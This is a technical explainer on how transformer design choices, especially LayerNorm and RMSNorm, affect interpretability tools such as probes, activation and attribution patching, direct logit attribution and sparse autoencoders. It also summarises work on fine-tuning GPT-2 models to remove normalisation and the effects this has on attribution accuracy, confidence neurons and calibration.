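# How architecture and normalisation choices affect later interpretability work on transformers

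## Background: the parts of a transformer and the tools used to inspect it

A transformer is a kind of neural network that takes in a sequence of text fragments and predicts the next one. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Interpretability researchers try to work out from the numbers inside such a network how it arrives at a prediction, including where it holds a piece of information and whether it uses that information. Teams that design language models choose components for speed, stable training and accuracy, and rarely with this research in mind. But the methods for studying a finished model depend on assumptions about how it was built, and a component that speeds up training can make one of those assumptions false.

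### How a token passes through the model

A good model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum" alone. An embedding table then maps each token to a vector, which is a list of $d$ numbers. In small models $d$ may be a few hundred, and in large ones it can reach the tens of thousands. Each of the $d$ coordinates is called a channel.

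The model keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream. This vector passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) block. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector rather than replacing it.

The attention block moves information between tokens. It contains several heads that work in parallel. For token $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and for every token $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. All of these are linear functions of the vectors that enter the block. The head then forms weights and an output:

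$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Tokens after $i$ get zero weight. In the example, a head at the last token, "of", might put most of its weight on the final piece of "Colosseum" and carry across information about where the building stands. Software usually joins the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, because that is faster. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the results, so researchers can study one head at a time.

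The MLP block handles each token separately. In its simplest form it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

where the activation function $g$ is a simple non-linear function that acts on each coordinate by itself. The values that come out of $g$ are the neurons. Each neuron's value multiplies one fixed vector, a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, and the block's output is the sum of those scaled vectors. Modern models typically use a gated variant, SwiGLU, which multiplies two linear functions of the input together after bending one of them:

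$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\, x\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication, and SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Many of the largest models replace the single MLP with a set of "experts", and a small router network picks a few of them for each token.

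### Normalisation and the final scores

The blocks do not receive the raw residual stream. A normalisation layer first rescales the token's vector to a standard size, which keeps training stable. There are two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k} x_k, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k}(x_k-\mu)^2}$$

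RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k} x_k^2}$$

The model learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during training, and implementations add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Zhang and Sennrich hypothesised that the benefit comes from the rescaling and that the centring is dispensable. Apart from $\beta$, the two formulas are the same when the mean is already zero.

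Ignoring $\gamma$ and $\beta$, LayerNorm turns the four-channel vector $(2, 4, 4, 6)$ into about $(-1.41, 0, 0, 1.41)$, and RMSNorm turns it into about $(0.47, 0.94, 0.94, 1.41)$. If the last channel changes from 6 to 600, RMSNorm gives roughly $(0.007, 0.013, 0.013, 2.0)$. The first three channels have not changed in the residual stream, but the next block receives them as values close to zero because all the channels share one divisor.

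RMSNorm has become the dominant choice in recent language models, according to *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026), and the default position for it is in front of each block. This arrangement is pre-norm. Following Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, we can write one pre-norm block as

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)\big)$$

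where $h_i$ is the residual stream before block $i$ and $F_i$ is the attention or MLP computation. (Attention also needs the other tokens' vectors, which the notation leaves out.) A model with $L$ layers has $2L$ such blocks. Chaining them gives

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{2L} F_i\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)\big)$$

The final vector is the embedding plus everything the blocks added. Whatever a block adds stays there unless a later block adds its opposite.

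Pre-norm is standard but not universal. The original transformer used post-norm, $h_{i+1} = \mathrm{Norm}(h_i + F_i(h_i))$. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes post-norm as harder to train because its gradients can explode. Among recent open models, Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* singles out OLMo 2, which normalises each block's output before the addition, and Gemma 3, which normalises both the input and the output (sandwich norm). Raschka finds current models otherwise surprisingly close to GPT-2 (2019).

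After the last block, the model applies one more normalisation layer and then the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalised vector with a column is that token's score, or logit. A softmax converts the logits to probabilities. The model does this at every position in the prompt. To generate longer text, it appends the chosen token and runs again.

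### Loss and perplexity

Designers need a number for comparing two versions of a model, and the usual one is cross-entropy loss. For a test text of $T$ tokens it is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A model that gives "Rome" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 at that position; at 0.9 the loss falls to 0.11. Training minimises this loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^{\mathcal{L}}$, and corresponds to a number of equally likely candidates for the next token. A model that always spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens has a perplexity of 20. An increase of 0.01 in loss raises perplexity by about 1%.

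Both numbers roughly measure capability. They can be compared only between models that are tested on the same text and split it into tokens the same way. Because both are averages, a model can lose a rare skill while its loss barely changes, so developers also run benchmarks on particular tasks.

### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, for example that a passage is in Korean or that a review is favourable. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that there is no agreed definition beyond that. Most of the tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which in its simplest form holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations (the vectors inside the model). The further a vector extends along that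 direction, the more strongly the feature is present. The classic example comes from older word vectors, where subtracting "Spain" from "Madrid" and adding "France" gives a vector close to "Paris".

A single neuron often responds to more than one feature, in which case it is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible reason is that the model's features lie along directions that do not line up with single neurons, so each feature is spread over many neurons. The other is superposition, where the model stores more features than it has dimensions.

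In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. On a flat sheet, only two arrows can be at right angles to each other, but five can be drawn around a circle if some overlap is acceptable. The overlap causes interference when several features are present together. If each feature is rare, this seldom happens, and the model gains more from the extra features than it loses to interference. Elhage and colleagues expect the residual stream to be especially crowded because an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the preceding neurons outnumber the channels by 100 to 1, and all of them communicate through the same $d$ numbers.

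Neurons and channels also differ in whether they form a privileged basis. Neurons do, because the activation function $g$ acts on each one separately, so rotating that space would change the computation. It is therefore reasonable to hope that individual neurons are meaningful. The residual stream has no such non-linearity. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. In theory, then, no single channel should be special, but this is an idealisation, and whether it holds in real models is an empirical question.

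Removing superposition would not by itself produce readable neurons. Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with a toy calculation. Suppose four equally common features, A to D, occur one at a time, and each determines a different next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Because the second loss is lower, training on cross-entropy can favour polysemantic neurons even where nothing forces features to overlap.

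### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. To look for sentiment, a researcher runs the model on a set of favourable sentences and a set of unfavourable ones, records the residual stream at some layer, and fits a linear classifier

$$p(\text{favourable}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the recorded vector and the sigmoid squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe sorts new sentences correctly, the information is present at that layer, and $w$ is a candidate for the sentiment direction.

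Linear probing assumes that the information lies along a direction and, in practice, that the channels have roughly comparable scales, since fitting procedures can work poorly when one channel is hundreds of times larger than the rest. Two other limits apply to any architecture. A powerful enough probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what information the model encodes. One check is to see how well the same probe does on randomised labels. The more serious limit, which Ferrando and colleagues stress, is that probe accuracy is a correlation, so the model may encode the information without ever using it.

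### Activation patching and attribution patching

Testing whether a model uses information in its activations requires an intervention. In activation patching, a researcher overwrites an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run and observes the effect on the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

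Lincroft and colleagues give a simple example. The source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and the target prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs the target again, replacing the activation at one layer and one token with the matching activation from the source run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the landmarks. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere. To measure partial shifts, researchers usually track the difference between the two answers' logits, here "Paris" minus "Rome". Repeating this over all layers and tokens maps where the information travels.

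Patching needs fewer assumptions about directions than probing does, because it moves whole activations. It does assume that the rest of the model can process the patched state normally. Replacing an activation with zeros or noise is therefore risky, because the model may break in ways that reveal little about the part under study. Patching also assumes that later components do not compensate for the change, which they sometimes do. A patch to one head's output also changes the total in the residual stream, and the next normalisation layer then rescales that whole total.

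The obvious drawback is cost, since every patch needs its own run. Attribution patching replaces all of those runs with an estimate from gradients. Let $m$ be the output measure, $a_{\text{target}}$ the activation in the target run and $a_{\text{source}}$ its counterpart in the source run. The estimated effect of the patch is

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{target}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{target}}}$$

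If a neuron has value 1 in the target run and 3 in the source run, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimate is an increase of 1. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply these numbers for every component. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculates that patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, while the gradient method takes about as much compute as four runs.

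Attribution patching also assumes that the model is approximately linear between the two activations. Nanda considers this assumption decent for small changes, such as the output of one head, and poor for large ones, such as a whole residual stream vector. That seems right, because normalisation and softmax are both nonlinear, and a larger change is more likely to leave the region where the gradient is accurate. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of case in which the estimate misses components that matter. In an exploratory tool, missing a component is worse than flagging one wrongly, because a researcher can check a false alarm with a real patch but has no reason to check a component that scored zero.

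### Direct logit attribution

The final vector in a pre-norm model is a sum, and the unembedding is linear. So one can ask how much each term of the sum contributed to a given score. Write $c$ for a component's output (one head, one MLP block or the original embedding), $u_w$ for the unembedding column of token $w$, and $s$ for the root mean square of the final residual stream. Then, leaving out bias terms,

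$$\mathrm{logit}_w = \sum_{c} \frac{(\gamma \odot c)\cdot u_w}{s}$$

and each term is the direct logit attribution of one component. Since adding a constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, a difference between two tokens' logits is more meaningful than a single logit.

Suppose that, before division by $s$, one late head contributes 3 to the "Rome" logit minus the "Paris" logit, one MLP block contributes 5, and everything else together contributes −2. If $s$ is 2, the attributions are 1.5, 2.5 and −1, which sum to the true logit difference of 3.

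This method relies on contributions adding up, which they do exactly only while $s$ stays fixed, but $s$ depends on all the components together. If deleting that MLP block's output made $s$ fall to 1.5, the head's share would rise from 1.5 to 2 even though the head's own output had not changed. Early accounts tended to leave this problem aside. Elhage and colleagues, for example, merge normalisation into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". The method also measures only a head's direct effect on the output, so a head that matters because a later head uses its result can score close to zero.

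A related tool, the logit lens, applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. It also assumes that earlier layers use the same directions as the last layer.

### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders

Probes need a researcher to name the feature in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find features without that, by undoing superposition. It is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions:

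$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each $d_i$ is a feature's direction and $f_i(x)$ is its strength. There are more features than dimensions, often many times more; the main SAE that Bricken and colleagues examine has 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. In the basic version, training minimises

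$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_i(x)$$

with the directions held to a fixed length. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most features at zero. On a Korean sentence, a successful SAE might use one strong feature for Korean text and a few weaker ones for the topic, in place of hundreds of partly active polysemantic neurons. Later variants enforce sparsity differently, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest features.

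Transcoders and crosscoders are variants of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so it describes the block's computation and not only its activations. A crosscoder learns one set of features that reconstructs activations across several layers or several models.

All of them assume that features are directions, that few are active at a time, and that squared error tracks importance. The last assumption is the most sensitive to architecture, because squared error ignores how the rest of the model uses $x$. If a token has a value of 1,000 in one channel and 1 in another, a 1% error in the large channel adds 100 to the squared error, while losing the small channel completely adds 1. Training the SAE will therefore favour accuracy in the large channel, even if later layers depend on the small one.

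A few huge activation values can affect the standard measures of reconstruction quality to different degrees. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. These values can dominate both the numerator and the denominator. A more direct test replaces the activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in the model and measures how much the cross-entropy loss rises.

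### What a design team can change

Trained transformers do not always satisfy the assumptions behind these tools. Many contain massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few channels at a few tokens, usually including the first. Many also have attention sinks, tokens that receive much of a head's attention regardless of their meaning, and some have outlier channels, whose values are unusually large across most tokens. A team can influence these features through its choice of normalisation layer, attention variant, activation function or optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training). A team that wants to use the tools therefore needs to know which choices break their assumptions, and how much avoiding those choices would worsen loss, speed or stability.

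## Normalisation as an obstacle to attribution, and how to remove it

Direct logit attribution is exact only while the final normalisation scale stays fixed, and the normalisation layer before every block causes the same problem. Researchers can fold most of a normalisation layer into the neighbouring weights, but not the division by the scale. They therefore either treat the scale as a constant during the analysis or retrain the model until it is one.

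### What folds into the weights

In a pre-norm model, a linear map follows every normalisation layer. It is the query, key and value matrices in an attention block, the input matrix in an MLP block, and the unembedding at the end. Write $W$ for that map and $b$ for its bias. The two steps together compute

$$W\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta\right)+b \;=\; \big(W D_\gamma C\big)\,\frac{x}{\sigma} \;+\; \big(W\beta+b\big)$$

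where $D_\gamma$ is the diagonal matrix with $\gamma$ on its diagonal and $C$ is the matrix that subtracts the mean. Nothing inside the two large brackets changes after training. A researcher can multiply the matrices out once, store the results as a new weight and a new bias, and throw away $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the mean subtraction. The model's outputs stay the same up to rounding. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point to an option in TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models, that does exactly this.

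Folding $\gamma$ into $W$ is worth doing before any study of the weights, because $\gamma$ can differ from channel to channel. Until it is folded in, the size of a weight is a poor guide to how strongly a block reads the corresponding channel.

No fixed matrix can compute the remaining step, $x/\sigma$. A linear map doubles its output when its input doubles, whereas RMSNorm gives the same output for $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$. The divisor also differs from token to token and, because all the channels share it, couples otherwise unrelated components. Batch normalisation, common in image models, avoids the problem because at inference it divides by averages stored during training, but it performs worse in language transformers.

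### Freezing the scale

The usual workaround is to freeze the scale. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, records $\sigma$ at each normalisation layer and token, and treats those values as constants, so that contributions add up. The result is exact for that run but only approximates what would happen if a component were different.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper on the company's method for mapping a model's computation, rely on this step. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose sparse features each read the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For a single prompt they then build a "local replacement model". The features take the place of the MLP blocks, constant error terms supply whatever the features miss, and the attention patterns and normalisation denominators keep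 the values they had on that prompt. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the summed weight of all the linear paths between the two. A backward pass that treats the frozen quantities as constants supplies these weights. The input to each feature is simply the sum of the influences that reach it, which makes it possible to draw the computation as a graph.

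On the original prompt, the replacement model matches the real one by construction. To test whether they still match after a change, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models at one token and compared the downstream effects. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over further layers, and the errors were far worse in the size of the changes than in their direction.

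They suspect that the missing denominators cause the mismatch in sizes. This seems plausible, because in the real model a perturbation that enlarges the stream also enlarges the divisor, which limits the effect, and the frozen version lacks this limit. Attention can't explain the mismatch, because attention patterns were held fixed in both models. However, the denominators were missing for every set of features, yet the sizes diverged more for larger sets, so the features probably account for part of the mismatch. A run with live denominators would separate the two causes.

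Freezing the normalisation denominators can also hide a mechanism the model may use to suppress old information. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues report a conjecture that this growth lets a layer suppress old information without writing its exact negative. The layer could instead write new information at a larger size, which would increase the denominator and shrink the old information. A graph with frozen denominators contains no edge for that effect.

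### How far off direct logit attribution is

A two-channel example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the model uses RMSNorm without $\gamma$, the final stream is $(3,4)$, one component contributed $(3,0)$ to it, and the output direction for some token is $(1,1)$. The root mean square of $(3,4)$ is $\sqrt{12.5}\approx 3.536$, so the token's logit is $7/3.536\approx 1.980$. Direct logit attribution assigns the component a contribution of $3/3.536\approx 0.849$ to that logit.

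If we remove the component and normalise again, the stream is $(0,4)$, its root mean square is $\sqrt{8}\approx 2.828$, and the logit is $4/2.828\approx 1.414$. This lowers the logit by only 0.566, so the attribution is 50% too high. Removing the component also shrank the divisor, which raised the rest of the logit. With a constant divisor $k$, the two methods would agree, since $7/k - 4/k = 3/k$.

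Attribution is less accurate for the other component, $(0,4)$. Its attribution is 1.131, a third higher than the first component's, but removing either one lowers the logit by 0.566.

The general formula is short. Write $r$ for the final stream, $c$ for the component, $u$ for the output direction, $s$ for the scale of $r$ and $s'$ for the scale of $r-c$. The drop in the logit when the component disappears is the component's direct effect, and

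$$\text{direct effect} - \text{attribution} \;=\; \big((r-c)\cdot u\big)\left(\frac{1}{s}-\frac{1}{s'}\right)$$

The error depends on the combined score of all the other components, multiplied by the change in the reciprocal of the scale $s$. A component whose vector is orthogonal to $u$ gets an attribution of zero, but deleting it can still move the logit substantially if the vector was long enough to affect $s$.

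Baroni and colleagues measured the error in GPT-2 Small by computing both quantities for every attention head on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the actual next token. The average absolute gap between the two was 49% of the average absolute direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

That is a large error for a standard tool, but the measurement involved deleting a head outright, and a milder intervention would move the scale less. The measurement also used single logits, whereas careful users of the method compare two tokens. Replacing $u$ with the difference between two output directions cancels any part of the error that both tokens share, so the typical error in a logit difference may well be lower.

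### Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning

If the trouble is that the scale varies, one can train the model to manage with a scale that does not. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for GPT-2 Small with 500 million tokens of further training. Baroni and colleagues, with Heimersheim among them, extended it to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter XL. They replace each LayerNorm with

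$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation over the tokens in recent batches, frozen at the moment of replacement. This differs from freezing during an analysis, where each token keeps its own recorded scale and the model itself does not change. Here every token gets the same divisor, the model has to learn to live with it, and the whole layer folds into the weights.

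Replacing every normalisation layer at once irreparably damages the model, so the layers are removed in a fixed order, with time for the loss to settle between removals. The layers before the MLP blocks go first, from the first block to the last. The layers before attention go next, each split in two to make training more stable. The copy that feeds queries and keys is removed from every layer, followed by the copy that feeds values. The final normalisation layer goes last. For GPT-2 Small, the removals begin at step 20 and end at step 104 of a 300-step run, at about half a million tokens per step. The MLP removals cause the largest spikes in loss, but the value path is the most fragile, and exploding gradients appear there most often.

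An auxiliary loss helps the model along:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

A penalty term applies to each token whose standard deviation at the final normalisation layer differs from a target $\hat\sigma$. The target is the average standard deviation over all tokens except the first token and end-of-text markers, which have unusually large standard deviations in GPT-2. The penalty still applies to these excluded tokens. An early protocol without this term worked for GPT-2 Small but failed to scale.

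Two sensible baselines for measuring how much removing LayerNorm hurts performance are the original model and a control that kept LayerNorm and got the same amount of fine-tuning on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. The Pile is a broader public dataset that includes a good deal of code, and "Pile-filtered" excludes any sequence containing a token that never occurs in OpenWebText.

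| Model | Added loss on OpenWebText, against the control | Added loss on Pile-filtered, against the control | Added loss on Pile-filtered, against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.025 |

Comparing against the control isolates LayerNorm's contribution better than comparing against the original model. For GPT-2 Large, nearly all of the drop in performance from the original comes from the extra training on narrower text, since the control shows nearly the same drop. The remaining gap stayed about constant with longer fine-tuning, so LayerNorm seems to give these models a small, lasting benefit.

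The first version of the paper concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, keeps the headline figure of +0.03 for GPT-2 XL but claims only that these models can perform comparably without LayerNorm at inference. The narrower claim is the right one, partly because of the XL model's results on unfiltered text.

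### The failure on unfamiliar tokens

On the full Pile, the converted XL model has a mean loss of 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original. The median rises only from 1.01 to 1.09. Three sequences out of 10,000, with losses as high as 5 million, produce almost the entire difference in the mean. In each of them, the high losses begin where a form feed, a tab or a second line break directly follows a line break, combinations that the fine-tuning data did not contain. In one, a file of Go source code, the loss jumps to about 600,000 at a single token and stays in the thousands or higher after that.

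A working final normalisation layer limits the size of the logits, because it gives the unembedding a vector of roughly constant length whatever the input. Dividing by a constant instead removes this limit, and an oversized vector in one layer can then presumably produce a larger one in the next.

The filtered benchmark does not show this failure because the filter removes exactly the sequences in which it occurs. The most common filtered token is the tab, an ordinary character that occurs over four million times in a sample of a million documents. A team that wants to ship a converted model would need to fine-tune it on data as varied as what its users will type.

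The failure is probably avoidable. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, converted the same four models by another route. Instead of switching layers off one at a time, they blend each normalisation layer with a fixed rescaling,

$$g\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(x)+(1-g)\cdot c\,\tilde\gamma\odot x$$

For LayerNorm, the second term also subtracts the mean. A single gate $g$ falls from 1 to 0 for the whole model, and the constant $c$ is the value that best matches the two branches when blending begins. This method's auxiliary loss pulls the final scale towards one number fixed in advance, whereas Baroni and colleagues recompute their target from each batch. The XL model trained with this method has a loss of 2.65 on the full Pile with every normalisation layer removed, and 2.53 with only the final one left in place.

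Kanavalau and colleagues prefer to keep the final normalisation layer because it makes training more stable, and removing the internal ones already brings nearly all of the gain in speed, which reached 1.18 times the normal throughput in a 30-million-parameter model. The choice is less obvious for interpretability, because direct logit attribution has to cross the final layer, so a model that keeps it also keeps the attribution error. Removing the internal layers would still simplify the paths between components, as circuit tracing requires. Kanavalau and colleagues did not test any interpretability method.

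### Attribution in the converted models

Direct logit attribution has an error of 0% in the converted GPT-2 Small, compared with 49% in the original and 58% in the fine-tuned control. The zero follows from algebra, as in the two-channel example, so the measurement confirms that the conversion worked.

Attribution patching was the more interesting test. Nanda, who proposed the method, had called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for it. Changing a vector's length doesn't change its normalised version, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. In the two-channel example, the gradient of the logit at $(3,4)$ is about $(0.045,-0.034)$, so the gradient method estimates that removing $(3,0)$ lowers the logit by 0.136. The actual drop is 0.566. The gradient method therefore captures less than a quarter of the effect, while direct logit attribution overestimates it by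 half. Both methods would be exact if the divisor were constant.

Researchers had therefore expected attribution patching to work better without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts from a standard task, in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to be inaccurate, and compared its estimates with the results of real activation patching. The estimates were no more accurate for the converted model than for the control. Averaged over layers, the improvement in error was −0.026 with a standard deviation of 0.082, indistinguishable from zero.

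They conclude that other nonlinearities must limit the method. The attention softmax is a good candidate, since Kramár and colleagues had already traced some of the method's misses to it. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and one scores 10 higher before the softmax. Its weight is 0.99995 and the gradient is almost zero. A patch that changes the difference from +10 to −10 completely reverses the head's attention, but the estimated change in the weight is only about 0.0009. Kramár and colleagues also describe a second failure that, like the first, can occur without a normalisation layer. A component may affect the output both directly and through later components, with opposite signs. When the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in the gradient can reduce the estimate to almost nothing.

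The result comes from one small model, one task and the largest kind of patch, a whole residual stream vector. Normalisation could still matter when patching the output of a single head, where the changes are smaller. But a design team should not expect to make attribution patching reliable by changing normalisation alone, and people who use the method still need to confirm important results with real patches.

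### What else changed inside the models

In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector normally jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, far above that of other tokens. After conversion, it stays between roughly 300 and 500 throughout the model. The auxiliary loss pushes in this direction, but the change also appeared in runs without it. The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55.3% to 45.3%, so most attention sinks survive without the oversized vector. Some of this drop may come from fine-tuning alone, because the comparison is with the original model and not the fine-tuned control.

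The converted models are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, which is lower when probability concentrates on fewer tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The calibration error (the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it is right) rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. In GPT-2 XL, the calibration error rose much less, from 0.022 to 0.025.

One cause is that conversion disables the model's confidence neurons. These sit in the last MLP block and have large output weights, but they write in directions that have almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding. Stolfo and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they act through the final normalisation layer. Suppose two tokens have scores of 4 and 0 before division by the normalisation scale, which is 2. The logits are then 2 and 0, and the first token gets a probability of 0.88. If a confidence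 neuron writes a long vector that raises the scale to 4, the logits become 1 and 0 and the probability drops to 0.73, so the model is less confident but ranks the tokens in the same order. This is the case from the error formula in which attribution is zero despite a real effect, so direct logit attribution alone would have missed these neurons.

Baroni and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. In the original model, entropy fell by more than 3% while the loss changed by only 0.1%. Neither changed in the converted model. This is good evidence for Stolfo's account, because removing the proposed mechanism also removed the effect.

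The dead neurons don't explain everything, though. When the researchers disabled the top three in the fine-tuned control for GPT-2 Small, its entropy matched the converted model's, but a gap of about 0.06 in loss remained. Kanavalau and colleagues offer a further reason for overconfidence, which lies in the training itself. While a final normalisation layer is present, making the last vector longer does nothing to the loss, so training exerts no pressure to do it. Without one, length becomes useful. If $z_y$ is the logit of the correct token, $p_y$ its probability and $m>0$ its lead over the runner-up, then

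$$\langle \nabla_h \ell,\, h\rangle \;\le\; -(1-p_y)\,m \;<\;0$$

where $h$ is the last vector and $\ell$ the loss. In words, whenever the model is right, a training step lengthens $h$. With two candidates at logits 2 and 0 the loss is 0.127, and doubling both logits cuts it to 0.018 although the model has learned nothing new. In their small models trained from scratch, logits grew rapidly once the final layer was gone, and the fixed-target loss largely stopped it.

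### Whether a converted model can stand in for the original

Baroni and colleagues released their models for study either in their own right or as proxies for the originals, and they advise caution about the second use. The first use seems unproblematic, because a converted GPT-2 is a working language model with fewer complications, and researchers can study it to learn how transformers in general solve a task.

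The converted model is safest as a proxy for mechanisms that don't depend on the normalisation scale, and even there a finding is a hypothesis until someone repeats the intervention on the original model. It is misleading for mechanisms that do depend on the scale, such as the one confidence neurons use. These neurons keep their large weights and characteristic directions after conversion, so a search through the weights would still identify them correctly, but they would have no effect. A researcher who then tested them in the converted model would wrongly conclude that the original doesn't regulate its confidence this way.

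A reader commenting on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, Heimersheim's forum post about the first conversion, suggested training the new model to match the old one's full probability distribution at each token, rather than only to predict the next word of the text. This might reduce the overconfidence, but it would not restore a mechanism that needs a divisor computed from the current input.

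A lab can also convert the model before release and deploy the converted version. This removes the proxy problem, because the model under inspection is the one in use, but it adds loss and risks failures like XL's.

It is unclear whether that is feasible today, because nobody appears to have published results for a converted large model more recent than GPT-2. In a forum summary of *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the team reports that it started on Pythia, a family of open research models from 2023, but ran out of time. The conference slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* still list generalisation "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)" as an open question and give no figures for Pythia. Kanavalau and colleagues worked only with GPT-2 and with models of up to 30 million parameters trained on simple stories. Their small models, trained from scratch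 with tapering, ended with a loss 0.7% to 1.8% higher than normal.

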